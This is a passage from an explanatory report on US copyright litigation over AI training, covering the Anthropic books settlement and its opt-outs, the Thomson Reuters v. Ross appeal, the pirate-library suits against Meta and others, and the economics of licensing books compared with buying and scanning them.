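The settlement pays roughly $3,100 a work after costs. On these assumptions, an owner who was certain to win in court would need an award of about $6,500 a work to match that, and an owner with a 50 per cent chance of winning would need about $11,300. Both figures would be lower if the court also ordered Anthropic to pay the winners' legal fees.

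An author who has to split the settlement with a publisher has less to lose by suing, as long as the contract lets the author keep the whole award. Gilbert would have received about $1,550 from the settlement. He has no lawyer to pay, so an award of $3,000 would leave him better off, not counting the value of his time.

The opt-outs gave reasons besides money. Carreyrou's group wanted "full control" of their case and said class settlements let companies resolve valuable claims "for pennies on the dollar". The *Shakespeare* plaintiffs' lawyer, James Bartolomei, said in a press release that a jury should decide what Anthropic owes them (EIN Presswire, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, 2026). He also said investors deserved to know about the company's copyright exposure before it sold shares. Anthropic went public in November, before the case was resolved.

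The Guild agreed that the settlement payment "feels paltry", but thought Anthropic was very unlikely to settle separate suits for more per book. It also warned authors about the burden of sitting for depositions and handing over emails. Some owners were content. One commenter on Writer Beware's article about the approval wrote that a relative with several listed scholarly books was happy to be paid for the piracy, and happy that Claude was using the books to answer questions.

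The Guild's warning about delay has been accurate so far. Carreyrou's group and Anthropic have until 14 June 2027 to hold a mediation session, but PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) notes that the court requires parties to choose such a process and that this is no sign of a deal. In *Shakespeare*, lawyers can add plaintiffs until 15 January 2027 and will exchange evidence until the end of June. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026), the conference to set a trial date will be on 28 March 2028, sixteen months after class members began receiving their money.

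## What does the case change for other AI companies?

*Bartz* has changed how copyright owners sue AI companies more than it has changed the law. A settlement sets no precedent, and no other judge has to follow Alsup's order that training on the books was fair use. But even after that ruling, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over its downloads of pirated books. Lawyers for other copyright owners noticed, and many of their suits now focus on where a company got its books.

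### Rulings on AI training since June 2025

US courts have rarely ruled on whether AI training is fair use. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three decisions at the end of July: Alsup's for Anthropic, Chhabria's for Meta, and the Delaware ruling against the legal research company Ross Intelligence. In February, Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026) described a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but sharp disagreement on other issues. That consensus rests mainly on the rulings of Alsup and Chhabria, who sat on the same court and disagreed about piracy and market harm.

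The Third Circuit in Philadelphia issued the first appeals court ruling on the question on 29 September 2026, upholding the decision against the AI developer Ross (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

Ross built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service. The "great" passages were mostly the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

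In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for much the same purpose. It advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to Ross.

The Third Circuit's decision weakens Alsup's reasoning less than the result suggests. He had distinguished the earlier Ross ruling because Ross's search engine didn't generate new text, and the Third Circuit also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative. A novelist would find it hard to show that Claude substitutes for one novel the way Ross substituted for Westlaw, but a news publisher whose readers now ask a chatbot for the news might find it easier.

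Rights holders read the decision more broadly, as in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), which gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use and argued that the court had misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected arguments based on the decision to reach other courts almost immediately.

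The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but most of the large AI cases are in California and New York. In June 2026, the authors who lost to Meta in California asked Chhabria for permission to appeal immediately, pointing out that judges had already reached different answers (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). By the end of July, Contreras recorded that there would be no early appeal. The Ninth Circuit will probably have to wait until Chhabria has dealt with the rest of the case.

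The next big decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is overseeing the suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The Authors Guild announced on 24 November, in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), that the two sides had finished their written arguments on summary judgment. Stein still had to schedule a hearing.

The US Justice Department has taken OpenAI's side on training. In a 20-page statement filed on 1 September, it told Stein that requiring "paid licensing" would put US AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026). This industrial policy argument fits awkwardly into a test in which judges consider harm to the market for the copied work. The department also argued, more conventionally, that judges should consider training separately from any infringing output a model later produces. In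 *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, law professor Sag (2026) thought the department had mostly got the law right, though Stein doesn't have to agree with either of them.

### Is downloading from a pirate library a separate wrong?

Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use from training, while Judge Chhabria assessed Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training. No appeals court has decided which approach is correct, and the question is now before Judge Stein.

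On 29 October 2026 he received two opposing briefs from outsiders to the case. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argued that getting training material from "unsavory sources" matters to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, but is "not a distinct use". Sag accepted that a developer's lawful access to a work may be relevant in some circumstances. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replied that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. It also argued that training is not transformative and that OpenAI was wrong to rely on Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings.

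The approach a judge takes can determine how much a developer owes and whether its model is at risk. Suppose a company downloads 100,000 registered books from a pirate library, keeps them and trains a model on them. Under Alsup's approach, it can win on training and keep its model but still owe at least $75 million for the library, at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work. If a judge treats the download and the training as one use, the company either wins on both and owes nothing, or loses on both. Losing on both might not increase the damages, because courts award them per work, but it would let the owners ask for an order against the model and make every future training run risky.

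Copyright owners therefore have a difficult choice. Alsup's approach, which treats downloading pirated books and training on books as separate uses, gives them a good chance of money but no control over training. If they argue that downloading and training are a single use, they could win both money and control, but they also risk getting neither.

### Suits built on the downloads

Wolters Kluwer describes a "Shadow Library Strategy", a name coined by the law professor Edward Lee. Plaintiffs' lawyers sue over the pirated copies and avoid the argument over training, where judges have so far leaned towards the developers. Most new suits over books include a piracy allegation.

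The table shows the main suits of this type, apart from those that owners who opted out have brought against Anthropic.

| Defendant | Who is suing | Claimed source | Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Thirteen authors (*Kadrey*) | LibGen and Anna's Archive | Uploading books while downloading them | Training claim lost, uploading claim still open |
| Meta | Entrepreneur Media | LibGen and Anna's Archive | Downloading and sharing books | Trial on 3 May 2027 |
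| Meta | Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella, and John Carreyrou's company Cambronne | LibGen and Anna's Archive | Downloading and sharing books | Gathering evidence |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | The Authors Guild and authors | Pirate libraries, including LibGen | Using books to build ChatGPT and Copilot | Awaiting a hearing on summary judgment |
| Anthropic | Concord and other music publishers | BitTorrent downloads | Downloading songbooks, infringing outputs, removing copyright information | Claims dismissed on 4 November, with permission to amend |

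Authors also brought proposed class actions against Apple and Salesforce in the autumn of 2025, largely over Books3. Relying on Books3 may weaken their cases. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3 because its filenames made the books too hard to identify, and other defendants can make the same objection.

Meta is likely to face a trial first. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) reports that Chhabria moved Entrepreneur Media's trial three weeks earlier and told Meta's lead lawyer that it would not be postponed.

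The facts of Meta's case are similar to Anthropic's. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 and decided to train on it the following spring, after the question of licensing had reached Mark Zuckerberg. Meta downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger pirate collection, in early 2024. Alsup might have asked why Meta kept the LibGen files for months before deciding to train on them. Chhabria has already held that downloading for training can be fair use, so the plaintiffs need to focus on something else.

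Rightsholders have concentrated on uploading. Meta says that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because BitTorrent was an efficient way to get the files and its users upload to each other by design. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* describes how the publishers tried to disprove this. In August 2026 they demanded records of every BitTorrent program OpenAI and Anthropic had used since 2019, including its settings. They reasoned that if a rival had managed to turn uploading off, Meta could have done so too.

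Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the demand, reasoning that an expert could test the programs to see what they allow. But he has made Meta hand over much more about its own conduct. In September he ordered it to produce the logs of commands that staff typed on the servers it used for BitTorrent, which may show how they configured the program. There was already evidence that a Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploads after a download finished, though apparently not during it. That evidence makes it harder for Meta to argue that uploading was unavoidable.

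In October Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download the two collections or to use BitTorrent to do it. Meta also has to explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026).

A loss for Meta in May would not necessarily lead to a settlement like Anthropic's. The first trial concerns one publisher's works, while Anthropic faced a certified class action covering nearly half a million works. Meta also earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so it can afford to lose a trial and appeal. A class action would put more pressure on Meta. Textbook authors proposed one in July 2026 over the training of its Llama models, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*, but a judge would have to certify the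 class first.

Owners of other kinds of work are also using the theory. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a pornography studio's claim that Meta had downloaded its films to train AI, according to Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training*. The judge found enough in the complaint to suggest a "coordinated effort" to gather data. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding against Meta.

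### The music publishers and Anthropic

The music publishers' second suit against Anthropic resulted directly from *Bartz*. Concord, Universal and ABKCO had been suing Anthropic over song lyrics since 2023. They learned from Alsup's rulings that the company had also used BitTorrent to download pirated books, including songbooks. They asked to add this to their suit in August 2025, and the judge in their case refused that October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). So they filed a new case.

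The publishers are seeking $3 billion in the new suit. Their main motion in the first suit concerns 499 songs, for which a court could award at most about $75 million.

The 4 November dismissal, which Law360 reported, was probably a smaller win for Anthropic than it sounds. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) shows that Amodei asked the judge to dismiss the claim that he was personally liable for the BitTorrent downloads, while Anthropic challenged only the claims about Claude's outputs and about removing copyright information, such as songwriters' names. The downloading claim against the company itself has therefore probably survived.

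The first suit may clarify the law more, because it also challenges Claude's output, which the *Bartz* authors did not. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed their lyrics both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output, and that neither was fair use. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarises the motion.

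At a day-long hearing on 21 October, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence of the training. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by the model might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery". Judges often test both sides at hearings, and neither remark is a good guide to how she will rule. If she rules that the training was fair use but some of the outputs were not, her decision would be consistent with Alsup's, because he said infringing outputs would make a different case.

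Other music companies have followed. In October, one accused Anthropic of pirating songs from the internet and stripping out their copyright information, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic is fighting a similar claim by BMG using a recent Ninth Circuit decision about GitHub, the code-sharing site. That claim is about missing credits, so other developers would learn little about fair use from a win for Anthropic.

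### Has any other AI company settled?

Reuters wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI company to have settled a US class action by copyright owners over AI training material, and that still appears to be true. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 suits at the end of August and marked *Bartz* as "class settled". OpenAI and Meta, the most obvious candidates to settle next, were still fighting their cases in the autumn.

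Some smaller developers have settled with individual companies. The map shows that one of the three major record groups had settled with the AI music service Suno, and two of the three with its rival Udio. Unlike Anthropic's settlement, those deals included licences for new services. The record groups could license a whole catalogue. That would have been much harder for a class of authors and publishers who mostly have no dealings with each other, and Alsup had certified the class to sue over piracy, not to negotiate for future use.

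### Is $3,000 now the price of a book?

Anthropic agreed to pay $3,000 a book to end a lawsuit, not to license the books, so the figure does not establish what a licence should cost.

The settlement amount reflects the range of statutory damages and the chance that the copyright owners would lose. It has little to do with what a particular book is worth as training material, because the payment is the same for every claimed work.

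The best-known licence for comparison is one HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors in November 2024, for AI training by a company that Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. The three-year licence paid $5,000 per title, split equally between the author and HarperCollins, and authors could refuse it.

| What the developer pays for | Price per book | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic settlement | About $3,100 | An end to claims over past copying, and no right to use the book again |
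| The HarperCollins licence | $5,000 | Permission to train on the book for three years |
| A print copy to scan | Perhaps a few dollars to a few tens of dollars | A file it can keep, and a fair use argument for training on it |

The last price is a rough guess from reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books.

The settlement can't have set the price of the HarperCollins offer, which came ten months earlier. The offer also covered only selected titles, and a developer that wanted millions of books would expect to pay less for each. Academic publishers have announced deals worth tens of millions of dollars in total without disclosing a price per book. One disclosed price and one settlement are not enough to establish a going rate, though an author's agent can cite the $3,000 in a negotiation.

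Whether such deals amount to a market also matters legally, because a lost market can count against fair use. The Copyright Alliance told Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. Sag answered that copyright owners can't control the market for a transformative use, and that licences bought for access to files or to avoid a lawsuit don't prove a wider market exists. By that reasoning, the Anthropic settlement isn't evidence of a market, because Anthropic was paying to end a lawsuit.

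### Buy and scan, or license?

The obvious lesson of *Bartz* for a developer that wants books cheaply is to do what Anthropic did from 2024, which was to buy one print copy of each and scan it. Wolters Kluwer calls Alsup's ruling on purchased books a "green light". Buying and scanning the four million or so different works in Anthropic's two pirate collections would cost $80 million at $20 each, while licensing them for three years at HarperCollins's price would cost $20 billion.

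Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know About Participating* takes the opposing view, that the settlement encourages developers to use "legitimate AI licensing markets". This is partly wishful, because the settlement punished piracy but left the cheaper legal route open. Anthropic took that route in 2024 instead of pursuing licences.

AI developers still have good reasons to pay for a licence. It gives them clean files instead of scans, and it can cover material that nobody sells in print. It also remains valid if an appeals court decides that training is not fair use. Wolters Kluwer expects some companies to sign licences they don't strictly need, because defending a class action can cost millions even if they win.

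Sag argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. This is more plausible for web pages than for books. The settlement's administrator found contact details connected with nearly every listed work, so a developer could find most of the owners of registered books. But those books were the easy ones to trace because they had registrations and book numbers. Even then, many of the owners were still arguing months later about how to divide the money, and owners would have the same arguments under a licensing scheme.

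Developers will probably scan ordinary books in bulk and license material that they can't buy in a shop or want to quote from. That depends on training remaining legal. If Judge Stein or an appeals court rules that training isn't fair use, a developer that bought and scanned every book would have little more protection than one that pirated them.
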